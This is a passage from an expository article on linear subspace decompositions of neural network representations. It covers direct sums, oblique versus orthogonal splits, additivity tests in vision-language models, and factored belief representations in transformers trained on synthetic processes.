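# Linear subspace decompositions of neural network representations and how to test for them

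## What it means for a representation to split into subspaces

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. This new list is the layer's *hidden representation* of the input, and each position in it is a neuron. In a language model, every layer computes one such list for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each list has 3,584 numbers in the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 4,096 in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

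A linear subspace decomposition is a proposal that a network's list of activations is a sum of components, each of which varies only within its own subspace and carries different information. For example, one component might carry a sentence's grammar and another its meaning, or one might carry the objects in a picture and another its artistic style. Most single neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated properties, and researchers have often concluded from this that networks lack separate parts. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, object that this conflates specialised neurons with modular computation. The computation can be modular even if the neurons are unspecialised, because the parts may lie along directions that combine many neurons.

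### Vectors, subspaces and projections

A vector is a list of D numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point in D-dimensional space. Adding two vectors means adding their corresponding numbers, and multiplying a vector by 3 makes its arrow three times as long. A *linear subspace* is a set of vectors in which adding any two members, or multiplying any member by a number, gives another member. In ordinary three-dimensional space, the subspaces are the origin alone, the lines and planes through the origin, and the whole space.

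A *basis* is a set of vectors that you can scale and add to produce every vector in the space in exactly one way. Every basis of a space has the same number of vectors, which is the space's dimension. The neurons give one basis, in which each neuron has a vector that is 1 for that neuron and 0 for all the others, but there are many other bases. Changing the basis changes the numbers that describe a vector, but not the vector itself. An *invertible* matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo, converts the old numbers to the new ones.

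A space V is the *direct sum* of subspaces A and B, written V = A ⊕ B, when every vector in V can be written in exactly one way as a vector from A plus a vector from B. This requires that A and B share only the zero vector and that their dimensions add up to the dimension of V. For example, three-dimensional space is the direct sum of a plane through the origin and a line through the origin that does not lie in the plane. Two different planes through the origin do not form a direct sum because they meet in a line, and a vector on that line could be assigned to either plane.

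Given a direct sum of A and B, the *projection* onto A along B keeps the A-component of a vector and discards the B-component. This projection depends on B as well as A, and it matches the familiar orthogonal projection onto A only if B is perpendicular to A. *NObSP* (2026), a method for explaining a network's predictions, uses the general version, the *oblique projection*. By definition, this projection sends every vector in the reference subspace B to zero, even one whose orthogonal projection onto A is nonzero.

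### Three families of split

Let h be the hidden representation and Q an invertible D-by-D matrix. Saha and colleagues describe a split through the transformed vector z = Qh, which falls into consecutive blocks:

z = [z_A, z_B, z_res], with block lengths that add up to D.

The subspace belonging to A is the set of all h for which the other blocks of Qh are zero. The third block is a residual for everything that belongs to neither A nor B. Saha and colleagues regard this block as essential because any representation holds more than the two functions under study. A proposed split therefore consists of a matrix and a list of block sizes, and the type of split depends on the type of matrix it needs.

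If Q is a permutation, it only reorders the neurons, so the parts occupy disjoint groups of neurons. The vector is then the parts written one after another, which is called *concatenated structure*.

If Q is orthogonal (QᵀQ = I), it rotates the space, possibly with a reflection, and preserves lengths and angles. The subspaces are at right angles to each other, but each may involve every neuron. This is an *orthogonal split*, and after the rotation it looks like concatenated structure.

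The widest family allows any invertible Q, which may also stretch and shear. It includes the *oblique split*, whose subspaces do not meet at right angles, so no rotation can turn them into concatenated structure. Saha and colleagues limit the condition number of Q, the ratio between the most and the least that Q stretches any vector. Without this limit, Q could amplify a signal barely larger than noise until it looked like a part.

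Permutation matrices are orthogonal, and orthogonal matrices are invertible, so a split that works with a permutation works in all three families. The informative result is the narrowest family in which a split works. Researchers can learn Q from data, and the definitions do not depend on how they learn it.

### Two variables in two neurons

The smallest case has two neurons and two variables, a = 2 and b = 3. Concatenated structure would give h = (2, 3), one variable per neuron. Suppose instead that the network holds the same information turned by 45 degrees:

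h = ((a−b)/√2, (a+b)/√2) = (−0.71, 3.54).

Both neurons now depend on both variables, so recording either one while varying a and b would show mixed responses. The two variables are still separable, because the vector is a times (1, 1)/√2 plus b times (−1, 1)/√2, and those two directions are perpendicular. Rotating back by 45 degrees recovers a = (h₁+h₂)/√2 = 2 and b = (h₂−h₁)/√2 = 3.

For an oblique split, let a contribute along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1):

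h = a(1, 0) + b(1, 1) = (5, 3).

The line for b is 45 degrees away from the line for a. Projecting h orthogonally onto a's line gives (5, 0), so the reading for a is 5, which is actually a + b. Projecting h orthogonally onto b's line gives (4, 4), so the reading for b is 4, which is b plus half of a. The two projections add up to (9, 4) instead of (5, 3) because the overlap between the lines is counted twice. The oblique projection gives the correct values. It first removes the part of h that lies along b's line, which leaves (5, 3) − (4, 4) = (1, −1). Removing the same part from a's direction turns (1, 0) into (½, −½). The remainder of h is twice that, so a = 2. In general, the correct reading of a is h₁ − h₂, and the correct reading of b is h₂.

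In the oblique case, changing a moves h along (1, 0), but we recover a by taking the dot product of h with (1, −1). After a rotation alone, these two directions are the same. The distinction carries over to networks with thousands of neurons, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the point generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A linear probe (a weighted sum fitted to predict some property from h) and a steering vector (a vector that researchers add to h to change behaviour) are both lists of D numbers, but they transform differently under a change of basis, so treating one as the other assumes a choice of geometry.

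The other consequence is that projecting out a's line at right angles can fail to set a to zero. Deleting a from (5, 3) should leave b(1, 1) = (3, 3), but the projection leaves (0, 3). Computing a as h₁ − h₂ then gives −3, which is −b.

### How much the angles mean

Orthogonal splits are much easier to handle, so it matters whether the angles belong to the network or to our description of it. Yao and colleagues sort properties by the transformations that preserve them. Any invertible linear map preserves the dimensions of subspaces and of their overlaps, so two parts that form a direct sum still do after any change of basis. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve all right angles. Whether two subspaces are orthogonal therefore depends on the choice of inner product, the rule that turns two vectors into a number and thereby defines angles.

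At some places in a network, this choice makes no difference to the output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors at a language model's input. Multiplying them all by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by the inverse of M, gives an identical model with different coordinates. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar freedom at the output. A language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of the final representation and that token's own vector, so transforming the token vectors by A and the representations by the inverse transpose of A leaves every score unchanged. Such a transformation can freely change the angle between two parts. Yao and colleagues derive the same freedom inside an attention head, which compares "query" vectors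 with "key" vectors only by their inner product, and conclude that right angles measured there are not a property of the function the network computes.

They also consider the obvious reply that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles in those weights are a fact about the trained network. They accept this, but note that the fact concerns only one training run. Anyone making a broader claim has to show that the angles recur across random seeds.

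Another reason near-right angles are weak evidence is that they are common in high-dimensional space. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, prove that for a fixed number of directions drawn independently and uniformly at random, the probability of departing from mutual orthogonality by more than a set amount shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. With 4,096 neurons, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64 (0.016) in magnitude, where 0 is an exact right angle. We would therefore expect two learned directions to be almost perpendicular by chance alone.

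### Why a bare split is no finding

Every space of two or more dimensions has infinitely many direct sum decompositions. In the plane, any two different lines through the origin form one. In any space, a subspace and its *orthogonal complement*, the set of all vectors perpendicular to it, form an orthogonal split. So the claim that a model's hidden representations decompose into a direct sum of two subspaces is true of every model, trained or not.

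*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the claim that a representation splits into subspaces can be mistaken for a discovery. HARP is a method for detecting hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. It divides the space of hidden representations into a "semantic" subspace, for what the model is about to express, and a "reasoning" subspace, for its internal working. The division comes from the unembedding matrix, which converts the last hidden representation into one score per vocabulary token. The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives D perpendicular directions in the hidden space, each with a singular value that measures how strongly movement in that direction changes the scores. Directions with singular value zero have no effect on the next token, and HARP defines the reasoning subspace as their span. Since exact zeros are rare in practice,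 it uses the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values, and the other 95 percent span the semantic subspace.

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, so the procedure would return orthogonal "semantic" and "reasoning" subspaces that together span the whole space even for a matrix of random numbers. Evidence that the two subspaces separate semantics from reasoning must therefore come from the experiments.

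Hu and colleagues delete the reasoning component and find that the tokens the model would have picked stay at the top of the ranking. This shows that the smallest singular values are small enough to ignore, which is why they chose those directions, but they read it as confirming the direct sum. Their results on detecting false answers are more informative. They measure detection by AUROC, where 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect. On the question set NQ Open, with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a detector trained on the reasoning component reaches 84.0, compared with 67.6 for randomly chosen directions from the same decomposition and 62.9 for no projection. For LLaMA-3.1-8B the figures are 89.4, 59.5 and 70.4 respectively. The directions with little influence on the next token evidently hold something that helps a detector recognise false answers. That supports the detector, but the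 experiment doesn't measure reasoning, and a signal about falsehood could have other sources.

They come closest to testing the label with a demonstration that uses one question, about the capital of a made-up place called Epsilon. With no dimensions removed, the model invents a capital. With 8, 16 or 32 reasoning dimensions removed at an early layer, it gives a vague, harmless answer, and with 64 removed it invents a different capital.

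Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, had already called the same 5 percent the "dark" subspace and found that some components of a model write mostly into it. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) recounts that the representation of the start-of-text token lies almost wholly in this subspace, which lets that token serve as an attention sink, meaning it can receive attention without disturbing the prediction. The 2026 paper itself studies the dark component at later tokens, as a sign of how much a model relies on its context. The same construction therefore has three interpretations, and the algebra is equally compatible with all of them.

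### What turns a split into a claim

A split says something about a network once it comes with a further condition that could have failed. Researchers have used three sorts.

One is the statistical condition that the parts vary independently across inputs. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) searches for the rotation and block sizes that make the parts as independent as possible, and treats the result as the "natural" partition of the space. In the rotated example above, this condition recovers a and b if they are two fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The two neurons are then uncorrelated but still dependent, because if the first is at zero, a and b must be equal, and the second can only be at one of its extremes. The coordinates become independent only after rotating back by 45 degrees. But if a and b follow bell curves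 of the same width, the coordinates are independent at *every* angle, so independence doesn't single out any rotation. Ghosh and colleagues list a related nonlinear case among the known ways to get independent components that are mixtures of the true ones.

Another condition is that each subspace corresponds to something nameable in the world. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) use the example of an object on a grid that can move sideways, move up and down, and change colour. Their definition requires the representation to divide into subspaces so that each kind of change affects only one of them. Any basis within a subspace will do, including a rotated one. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) gives the stricter linear version, in which the space is written as Z₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Z_K and each group of changes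 acts on its own Z_k by matrices. A network can fail this test, and so can a list of variables. For example, turning an object in three dimensions about one axis and then another gives a different result from the reverse order, so Higgins and colleagues conclude that the three rotations must share a subspace. The definition doesn't specify which list of changes to start with, and they concede that some lists mix colour with position.

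The last condition is causal. Removing one part of the representation, or replacing its contents with those from another input (an interchange intervention), must change one function of the network and leave the rest intact. Saha and colleagues adopt the standard that neuropsychologists apply to brain damage, the *double dissociation*, in which removing part A impairs function A but not function B, and removing part B does the reverse.

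A decomposition can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Two parts can vary independently even if no later layer uses either. A probe can read a variable from a subspace that the rest of the network does not use. A subspace can also pass a removal test for a function while encoding other variables that nobody checked.

### Superposition, distributed codes and tensor products

Three other notions often turn up in discussions of subspaces, and counting dimensions keeps them apart.

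*Superposition* is the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues write a representation as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ its strength. When they trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions, and most features were absent most of the time, the five directions formed a pentagon. A direct sum in two dimensions has at most two parts. With five directions, each vector in the plane can be written as a weighted sum of them in infinitely many ways. The network can recover the features only because few are present together and a nonlinear step filters out the interference. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A representation can also combine superposition with a direct sum. Huang and Hahn trained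 a toy network to store 40 features in 12 dimensions, in two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group present at a time. The groups ended up in two perpendicular subspaces, with superposition inside each.

In a *distributed code*, many neurons take part in representing each thing. A code can be distributed whether or not it has separate parts. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) treats a distributed code as trivial if it is just a rotation of a code that nobody would call distributed, and compares the other kinds using coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a code with one neuron for every coloured shape needs 16 neurons. A code with one neuron for every colour and one for every shape needs 8, with four dimensions for colour and four for shape. A rotation can spread both over all eight neurons, and colour and shape will still have four dimensions each. A dense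 code gives each coloured shape its own on-off pattern and needs only 4 neurons. The rotated code and the dense code are equally distributed, but a weighted sum of neurons generally cannot pick out a colour in the dense code.

The *tensor product* has one dimension for every combination of the variables' values, whereas a direct sum has one for every value of each variable. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) count the dimensions each approach takes in a network that tracks several hidden factors with d₁, d₂, … possible states. Keeping a separate set of probabilities for each factor takes (d₁−1) + (d₂−1) + … dimensions. Each factor needs one fewer dimension than it has states because its probabilities add up to 1. Keeping a probability for every combination of states takes d₁ × d₂ × … − 1 dimensions. For five factors with three states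 each, the counts are 10 and 242.

The extra dimensions of the tensor product represent relations between factors. Suppose we know that two coins landed the same way up, but not which way. The tensor product has three free dimensions, because the probabilities of the four combinations must sum to one, and it can assign probability one half to two heads and one half to two tails. A direct sum has one dimension per coin, so it can represent only that each coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, which is also how it would represent two independent fair coins.

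## Whether factors are kept apart or combined

A network that handles coloured shapes could keep colour in one subspace and shape in another, or it could have a separate direction for every coloured shape. A linear probe can find the colour in either case, since it can add up the directions for the red square, the red circle and so on, so probing doesn't distinguish the two codes. They differ in how the representation changes when one factor changes, and in how many dimensions those changes span.

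### The additivity test

Suppose we record a network's vector for every combination of some factors' values, such as {red, blue, green} × {bike, house}. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, call the collection *decomposable* if each vector is a sum of one vector per factor value:

u(red, bike) = u_red + u_bike, and likewise for the other five.

They prove that this holds exactly when the difference between two of the vectors does not depend on the values that the two combinations share. For example, changing red to blue must add the same vector for a bike as for a house. If the vectors are sums, the shared terms cancel, so the condition holds. Conversely, we can reach any combination from the red bike by changing one factor at a time, and if each change always adds the same vector, the result is a sum.

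The vectors in the sum are not unique, because adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every object leaves every sum unchanged. Trager and colleagues make them unique by subtracting the overall mean and requiring each factor's vectors to sum to zero. The vector for red is then the average representation of all red things minus the average of all representations. The same averages give the closest additive fit when the collection is not decomposable, so researchers can measure how close any set of representations is to being decomposable.

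The requirement also limits how many dimensions the vectors span. A factor with n values contributes at most n − 1 dimensions, since its vectors sum to zero, and the mean contributes at most one more. The span of a decomposable collection therefore has at most 1 + Σ(nᵢ − 1) dimensions. For three colours and two objects, the maximum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, whereas six linearly independent vectors would span six dimensions.

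Whatever the additive fit misses is an *interaction*. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) uses a decomposition from statistics to split any such collection of vectors uniquely into a mean, a part for each single factor, a part for each pair of factors, and so on. The part for a pair is the average over all the other factors, minus the mean and the two single-factor parts. The collection is additive exactly when every part that involves two or more factors is zero. The vectors then vary in at most Σ(nᵢ − 1) dimensions, the count for a direct sum. With all interactions present, they can vary in as many dimensions as a tensor product.

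### A two-by-two case

With two factors of two values each, let u₁₀ be the vector when the first factor is 1 and the second is 0. Up to a constant, the interaction is u₁₁ − u₁₀ − u₀₁ + u₀₀. Take

u₀₀ = (0, 0), u₁₀ = (1, 0), u₀₁ = (1, 1), u₁₁ = (2, 1).

Changing the first factor adds (1, 0) whatever the second one is, and changing the second adds (1, 1) whatever the first one is, so the interaction is (0, 0). These two directions are 45 degrees apart, so an oblique split can pass the test just as an orthogonal one can. This is because additivity depends on which differences are equal, and an invertible linear map preserves those equalities.

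If u₁₁ moves to (2, 2), the interaction becomes (2, 2) − (1, 0) − (1, 1) + (0, 0) = (0, 1). Changing the first factor still adds (1, 0) when the second is 0, but it adds (1, 1) when the second is 1, so no choice of one vector per value reproduces all four points.

The altered example also shows that neither a low dimension nor a high R² (the share of the variance around the mean that a fit accounts for) establishes additivity. The four points lie in a plane, which is within the bound of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 dimensions. The best additive fit misses each point by only a quarter of the interaction, so its R² is 0.95, even though the interaction is as long as the original step for the first factor.

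### Additivity in vision-language models

Most of the evidence comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors. They are trained so that the vectors for an image and its caption have a large inner product. Captions suit the test because anyone can write one for every combination of factors.

MIT-States is a collection of photographs, each labeled with an attribute and an object. CLIP usually classifies them by comparing each photograph with a caption for every possible pair, which takes 28,175 caption vectors. Trager and colleagues replaced these with 360 averaged vectors, one for each attribute and each object, which discarded all interactions between attributes and objects. Accuracy at identifying the pair rose from 7.7 to 11.5 percent. On UT Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs, the same approach lowered accuracy from 12.4 to 10.8 percent. The interactions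 evidently contributed little to this task, but accuracies this low are weak evidence of how large the interactions are.

Some interactions carry meaning. For example, "green house" suggests a building for plants, but when Trager and colleagues averaged "green" over several objects, an image generator produced houses that were green in color. In the 2024 paper, the word pairs with large interactions in a sentence encoder were also those in which the words change each other's meaning.

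One reason to expect approximate additivity is that CLIP's inner product represents the logarithm of a probability, and adding logarithms multiplies probabilities. If the image vectors span the space, the caption vectors are additive exactly when the model treats the factors as *conditionally independent* given any image, meaning that once the image is fixed, knowing the colour word in the caption doesn't help predict the object word. The 2024 paper extends this result to any model whose last step turns inner products into probabilities, including a language model that predicts the next token. The result covers only the vectors that enter that last step, not those in earlier layers.

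Additivity can also come from the input format. An untrained transformer's embeddings are already roughly additive when each factor has its own token, because the model receives the factors separately. Trager and colleagues checked this with a small transformer that predicted a third variable from two others, each with ten possible values. When the two inputs were conditionally independent given the output, the embeddings were roughly additive before training and stayed so. When the data had no independent factors, the embeddings started out roughly additive, but training destroyed this. When the researchers scrambled the pairs so that the independent factors no longer matched the tokens, additivity was absent at first and emerged with training, which makes this the only one of the three cases where the network learned the structure.

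### The same test on images

Images don't present colour and shape as separate inputs, so additive structure in their embeddings is less likely to reflect the format of the input. Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Only Text* that this structure is also harder to measure in images, because real photographs are noisy and many combinations of attributes are missing. CLIP's normalised embeddings lie on a sphere, but adding vectors generally gives a point off the sphere. They therefore decompose the embeddings along the sphere's surface, which classifies combinations better than a linear decomposition. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) extends the method to models with a hyperbolic embedding space.

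*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) splits a picture into an object and a background, embeds each separately, and measures the cosine between the sum of these two embeddings and the embedding of the full picture. The cosine is high for CLIP and for SigLIP2, a similar model. But such a cosine also rises when all of a model's embeddings point in roughly the same direction, unless the embeddings are centred first.

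Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) made a more demanding measurement in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO (which learns from images without captions) on synthetic pictures that cover all combinations of properties such as shape, size and position. Before fitting one vector per property value, they kept only the directions that linear probes use and rescaled them to equal variance, so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the score. The fit's R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The pretrained models' representations are therefore partly additive, but much of their variance remains unexplained. Models with higher R² also did better at recognising properties in combinations that were absent from their probes' training data.

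The variety of the training data seems to matter more than the amount. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers from scratch on two properties at a time. Adding more images of the same combinations did not help the classifiers with new combinations. Adding more values and combinations did help, and additive representations appeared only when that variety was high. They also prove that when representations are additive, two combinations per value are enough for a classifier to get all the others right.

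### What an additive code cannot express

Keeping factors apart can make scenes with more than one object ambiguous. A red cube beside a blue sphere, for example, has the same colours and shapes as a blue cube beside a red sphere. An additive code represents both scenes as u_red + u_blue + u_cube + u_sphere, so it doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape.

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh measured how far CLIP departs from such a code. They rebuilt the embeddings of two-object scenes once from one vector per whole object and once from one vector per property. The R² values below use separate vectors for each object position.

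| Scene rebuilt from | CLIP, captions | Untrained, captions | CLIP, images | Untrained, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole objects | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| single properties | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Single properties account for most of the variance. The untrained networks also score far above zero, so a raw R² of 0.7 would mean little without comparing it with theirs.

The small remainder still encodes the combinations. After the researchers subtracted the single-property vectors from CLIP's caption embeddings, the accuracy of new linear probes fell from 1.00 to 0.06 for properties but only to 0.99 for objects. With images, it fell from 0.94 to 0.05 for properties and from 0.96 to 0.85 for objects. Although the object determines the colour, a linear probe can identify the object but not the colour, because an interaction averages to zero over all the objects of one colour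 while each coloured shape still has a vector of its own. An untrained image encoder shows the same pattern from a lower starting point (0.71 to 0.66 for objects), so the pattern isn't a product of training.

CLIP's interactions also follow no simple rule. Small networks trained to predict its image embeddings from a list of properties never exceeded 20 percent accuracy on objects absent from their training data. Uselis and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes, and these handled new objects when the scenes were varied enough. A formula that multiplies the property vectors element by element, in addition to summing them, predicted their embeddings well, while a sum alone failed on objects. So a network that has to keep track of pairings needs structure beyond one subspace per factor, which it can learn in training.

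### Additive factors on one line

A code can pass the additivity test and still not separate its factors. Take

u₀₀ = (0, 0), u₁₀ = (1, 0), u₀₁ = (2, 0), u₁₁ = (3, 0).

Suppose a representation encodes two binary factors along one line, with the first factor adding 1 and the second adding 2, so the four combinations sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The code is additive because the interaction is 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0, and someone who knows the code can work out both values from the position. But neither factor has a subspace to itself, so projecting out the line deletes both. A linear probe can find the second factor with a threshold at 1.5, but it can't find the first, whose value alternates between 0 and 1 along the line.

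Counting dimensions exposes the problem. For any two subspaces A and B,

dim(A + B) = dim A + dim B − dim(A ∩ B),

where A + B is everything that the two span together and A ∩ B is what they share. Here each factor has one dimension and together they still have one, so they share a direction. In the earlier example, with steps (1, 0) and (1, 1), the two factors have one dimension each and two together, so they form a direct sum.

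Because the count doesn't measure the angles between subspaces, Shai and colleagues also use an *overlap* score. They put perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace in the columns of matrices Q_A and Q_B, then compute the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B. These are the cosines of the principal angles, the successive smallest angles between the two subspaces. The overlap is the sum of the squared cosines divided by the dimension of the smaller subspace. It is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other.

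Neither measure can replace the other. Two lines at 45 degrees have an overlap of 0.5 and form a direct sum. Two perpendicular planes in three-dimensional space also have an overlap of 0.5, since their principal cosines are 1 and 0, but they meet in a line and so do not form a direct sum. The dimension count shows this, because 2 + 2 is more than 3.

In their 2026 paper on image encoders, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh give a reason why right angles might matter. They prove that, for properties with two values, if linear classifiers trained on different subsets of the combinations of properties all generalise to every combination and assign the same probabilities, the representation must be additive, with the directions for different properties at right angles. The result involves angles because gradient descent tends towards the classifier with the widest margin, and a margin is a distance. Actual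 encoders only partly fit this pattern. The average cosine between directions for different properties is 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network and about 0.54 between directions for the same property.

### Two ways to track several hidden factors

The image studies start from factors that people chose. Shai and colleagues instead use the process that generates a network's training data to derive what the network should represent, then work out what a combined code and a separated code would look like.

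The process has hidden states that evolve over time and emit tokens. In the ordinary case, each token x has a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ whose entries give the probability of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. An ideal predictor doesn't have to remember the whole text so far. It needs only the probability of each hidden state given that text, which Shai and colleagues call the *predictive vector* η. To update it after a new token, multiply it by that token's matrix and rescale:

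η → ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. Two texts with the same predictive vector have the same possible futures with the same probabilities, so no prediction requires telling them apart.

Suppose several such processes, or factors, run in parallel, and each visible token encodes all their outputs. In general, tracking their hidden states requires a *joint* representation, with a probability for every combination of states. But if each token's matrix is a tensor product of one matrix per factor, and the joint probabilities start as products of the separate ones (a *product state*), they remain products after every token. The factors are then conditionally independent given the tokens, so each factor's probabilities can be updated separately.

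Storing independent factors separately loses no information. If one factor is in its state A with probability 0.8 and another is in its state A with probability 0.3, the four joint probabilities are 0.24, 0.56, 0.06 and 0.14. Adding the first two gives back 0.8, and adding the first and third gives back 0.3. These additions are a linear map from the joint form to the separate one, and multiplying the separate probabilities reverses it. Shai and colleagues prove more generally that, on product states, a linear map into a direct sum of perpendicular subspaces loses no information. On other states it does lose information, as with the two coins known to have landed the same way up.

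Since the map is linear, a linear probe can recover each factor's probabilities from either representation, but the two differ in their number of dimensions. Product states form a curved surface that spans the whole joint space, so the earlier counts for five factors still hold, with 242 dimensions for the joint form and 10 for the separate one.

### The five-factor experiment

Shai and colleagues built training data from three copies of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits one of three symbols, and two copies of Bloch Walk, which emits one of four. No finite set of ordinary hidden states can generate Bloch Walk, but three numbers are enough to specify its predictive vector. Each combination of the five symbols became one arbitrary token, so the five factors could not be read from the token numbers. There were 3³ × 4² = 432 such tokens, plus a start marker. The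 networks were four-layer transformers trained only to predict the next token.

Linear regression recovered all five sets of predictive vectors from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Either form would allow this, so the researchers also counted how many principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by the variance they explain) it took to explain 95 percent of the variance. The joint form has 242 dimensions, but many carry little variance, so it predicts 135 components, while the separate form predicts 10. The networks needed about 100 at first and settled at 11.

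The main networks had a residual stream of only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint form, so this result alone could reflect a lack of space. As a control, larger networks with up to 480 dimensions had room for the 242 dimensions the joint form needs, and they still favoured the separate form. Longer sequences did not change the outcome.

A low total doesn't show that each factor has its own subspace. To find the subspaces, the researchers used a *vary-one* procedure:

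1. Fix the symbol sequences of four factors and generate many sequences for the fifth.
2. Record the network's activations and subtract their mean, which removes the contribution of the four fixed factors.
3. Repeat this for many settings of the fixed factors, pool the results and find their principal components.

The leading components span a candidate subspace for the factor that varied. Before training, the activations for each factor took up about as many dimensions as those for all five together, so the candidate subspaces overlapped heavily. After training, the five factors' dimension counts added up to 14, and the pooled data took up 12. The excess over the predicted 10 comes from the Bloch Walk factors, which each took up about four dimensions instead of two.

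Shai and colleagues interpret the near-match between 14 and 12 as approximate orthogonality. By the dimension formula, it shows only that the subspaces share few directions, and they could still meet at 45 degrees. The overlap score is the evidence for right angles. When the researchers compared the first two components of each factor, the score fell markedly during training for all ten pairs. It did not fall in the same way when they included more components, which is consistent with a two-dimensional subspace for each factor. A low score is unremarkable by itself, because two random planes in 120 dimensions would have an average overlap of only 2/120, or about 0.017. The drop is more informative, since the same measurement gave high overlaps before training.

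The separation begins at the network's input. After training, the table of token embeddings had about 12 important directions. A sum of one vector per hidden symbol would need that many, because each factor adds one direction fewer than its number of symbols, and three factors had three symbols while two had four (3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12). The embeddings of the 432 tokens had thus approximately taken on this additive structure, which is the one Trager and colleagues test for. The tokens were arbitrary, so unlike the captions in that work, they did not themselves show the network which symbols they stood for.

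The factors don't have to be independent overall. In another run, each factor's behaviour depended on the symbols of the factors before it in a chain, but the updates still factored once the token was known. Just 10 dimensions again explained 95 percent of the variance. Vary-one doesn't work here because changing one factor disturbs the next, so the researchers propose taking the subspaces from the regression weights instead.

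### When separation costs accuracy

So far the separate form was both smaller and lossless, so the joint form had no advantage. To make small size and losslessness conflict, Shai and colleagues replaced each token with a random one with probability ε. A reader of the sequence can't tell which tokens were replaced. A random token is misleading about all five factors at once, so the correct beliefs about the factors become correlated. The separate form can't store these correlations, so it is no longer lossless.

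At every noise level tested, from ε = 0.001 to 0.5, the networks first compressed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to 10 dimensions when ε was at most 0.05. With more noise, they later expanded and their predictions improved, but even at ε = 0.5 the final distribution of variance looked more like the separate form than the joint one.

The researchers conclude that transformers have an *inductive bias* towards separate factors, meaning that training favours such solutions even where others predict better. A less specific explanation is that gradient descent often learns the most useful patterns first, and the separate probabilities are probably more useful for prediction than the correlations between them. In the noise-free run, the activations dropped below 10 dimensions before settling, as we would expect if the network learned the factors' strongest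 features one after another. Under both explanations the separate form appears early in training, but we would expect it where correlations matter most only if there is a real inductive bias towards it.

The result partly replicated in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a state forward. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions needed about 10 components to explain 95 percent of the variance, like the transformers. With 64 dimensions it needed about 16, still far fewer than the roughly 136 of the joint form. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what the state keeps, already needed more components at 32 dimensions. A simple recurrent network with 256 dimensions was large enough for the joint form but still ended up closer to the separate one. The tendency to keep factors separate is therefore not unique to transformers, though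 it is stronger in them.

### From synthetic factors to language

Because the data was synthetic, the researchers knew the factors and could calculate 10 and 242 before training. A result near 135 would have refuted their hypothesis. The experiment shows that next-token prediction alone can lead a transformer to give hidden factors their own subspaces, even when it has room to combine them.

Shai and colleagues think it plausible that large language models do the same, and argue that the pressure to separate factors should be greater there, since a joint code for thousands of factors could not fit in any residual stream. But separating factors reduces the number of dimensions needed only to the extent that the factors of language are conditionally independent, and nobody has a list of those factors to check. In the experiment, every token revealed one symbol from each of five factors, whereas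 a word in a real sentence may carry a lot of information about the topic, a little about the tone and none about most other factors. There may also be more factors than dimensions, in which case no direct sum could hold them all and the network would have to use superposition.

Some of these tests are harder to apply to language models than others. To check a model's representations for additivity, one can write sentences in every combination of, say, tense and number. Vary-one is harder because it requires holding everything else fixed, and changing one property of a real text usually changes others. The count of 11 against 135 can't be used without a known generator to supply the predictions. Shai and colleagues measured where the variance lies, but did not delete one factor's plane to see whether the network then mispredicted only that factor's symbols.

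## Whether individual neurons line up with the parts

Rotating a representation doesn't change any of the measurements described so far (interactions, counts of principal components and overlaps between subspaces), so they can't distinguish concatenated structure from any other orthogonal split. Distinguishing them requires a test that depends on the neurons' axes, and such a test is informative only where those axes differ in some way from other directions.

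### When the axes can be special

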